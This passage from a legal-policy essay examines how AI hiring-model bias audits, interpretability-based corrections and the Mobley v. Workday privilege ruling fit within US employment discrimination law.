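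The law is less clear once a company's own audit has found the problem. The rule about mere awareness comes from cases about neutral practices with unequal effects, and a model that responds to race itself is not obviously neutral. A company that knew its model did this and kept using it would arguably have a weaker defence than one that knew only of unequal hiring rates, though this is not established law.

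Different kinds of internal evidence would also carry different weight. A successful probe would prove little, because it shows only that the model has information about race, as does a recruiter who reads an applicant's name. A plaintiff who relied on a steering result like Tripathy and Buckmann's would have to explain why it matters for an applicant whom the model assessed without steering. Most plaintiffs would find a large matched-pair test easier to run and to explain to a judge than an examination of the model's internals.

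Internal evidence may be more useful in disparate-impact cases. It could help prove causation, for example if a gap disappears when the auditor blocks the model's response to career breaks. Under Title VII, even if an employer shows that its practice is necessary for the business, a plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. An edit that removes most of a gap without making the selections worse could be such an alternative. Karvonen and Marks's edit is a candidate, but a court would need better evidence that it serves the employer equally well.

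### Whether a correction can itself be disparate treatment

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 sets the clearest limit. It bans employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban doesn't mention age or disability. Hardt and colleagues' correction sets a separate cut-off for each group, so an employer who applied it to an AI score by race or sex would probably violate the ban. The main uncertainty is whether every AI score counts as a test.

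The Supreme Court added another limit in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case if it used the results. But the Court said employers may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while they are designing it.

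Scholars disagree about what *Ricci* means for an employer whose audit finds bias in a model already in use. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, read the case as a reason to build fairness in from the start, because changing a model after seeing its results might resemble what New Haven did. Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the city had taken an opportunity away from identifiable people who had already sat the exam. In Kim's view, the law permits an employer to revise a model for future applicants because doing so takes nothing from anyone. Kim's reading fits the facts of *Ricci* better, but it offers less protection to an employer that reruns a corrected model on applicants it has already ranked.

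The corrections in use differ in where they rely on a protected attribute:

| Correction | Use of race or sex | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | The applicant's own group, at the time of the decision | The 1991 ban |
| Reweighting or changing past outcomes | Training records only | How far *Ricci* allows design choices that consider race |
| Moving activations to a midpoint | Labelled prompts used to find the direction, then one formula for everyone | Whether the adjustment is "on the basis of" race |
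| Predicting a better target | None needed at the time of the decision | Low, unless the employer chose the target to favour a group |

The midpoint edit is the hardest to classify. It doesn't use applicants' recorded race, but how far it moves each applicant depends on their position along the race direction. A challenger could argue that this adjusts results according to the race the model has inferred. The employer could answer that the edit puts all applicants at the same position along that direction, which is closer to hiding names from a recruiter than to adding points for one group. The employer's argument seems stronger because the edit is meant to stop race from affecting the decision, but the 1991 ban is worded broadly and has no exception for good purposes.

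Leaving a bias in place is risky too, whichever group benefits. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that plaintiffs from majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard than others. In researchers' tests, many recent language models favoured women and Black candidates. A White or male applicant rejected by such a model could therefore bring the same kind of claim as Mobley.

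### Whether companies must disclose their audits in court

The plaintiffs in *Mobley* asked for Workday's bias-testing data, but on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege allowed the company to withhold it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator.

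Privilege normally protects what clients and lawyers tell each other, but not the underlying facts. In *AI Governance*, Favro, a lawyer who writes about evidence in litigation, calls the ruling "a striking development" because it treated test data as more than facts. Beeler reasoned that the lawyers' choice of data could reveal their thinking. The plaintiffs objected that Workday had publicised its bias testing in a fact sheet, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests did not waive the privilege. A company can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who say its products harmed them.

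Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday's contracts give it no right to demand the data for this purpose. But some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Some of the relevant evidence may be in records that the plaintiffs have struggled to obtain, which affects how much weight to give Workday's later argument that no evidence shows its features scored most of the people in the age group.

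They did win access to Workday's own workforce reports and its documents for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so these records could indicate whether it knew of disparities.

The ruling covers one company's arrangements and doesn't bind other courts. Favro contrasts it with *In re OpenAI*, in which a court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs because it was a business document with little real involvement from lawyers. An ordinary engineering test, or an audit published under New York City's law, would have a much weaker claim to secrecy than Workday's tests.

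Lawyers such as Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have counsel direct their bias testing, which can keep the results privileged. The advice makes sense for a company that fears a lawsuit, and the protection may encourage some companies to run tests they would otherwise avoid. But Workday kept the privilege partly by restricting the data, code and results to people who needed them for legal advice. Engineers who can't see the results will find it hard to correct the model. The arrangement also conflicts with the audit procedure that Raji and colleagues proposed, in which auditors and engineers jointly write the plan for reducing risks and keep a file that later reviewers can follow.

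*The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (Ajunwa, 2020) proposes a doctrine of "discrimination per se," which would let applicants challenge a sufficiently troubling hiring practice without first proving a disparity. The employer would then have to show that the practice doesn't discriminate, so an employer without test results would be in a worse position than one with them. No US court has to follow the proposal, which would require a large change in the burden of proof.

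US credit law offers a more modest model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination keep the results private, but only if it takes corrective action when the test finds a likely violation. Employment law has no equivalent. The credit rule serves the people affected better than the *Mobley* ruling, which doesn't depend on whether Workday fixed anything its tests found. But it protects only tests that generate new information, such as sending pairs of test customers to a branch, and not statistical analysis of a lender's existing loan files.
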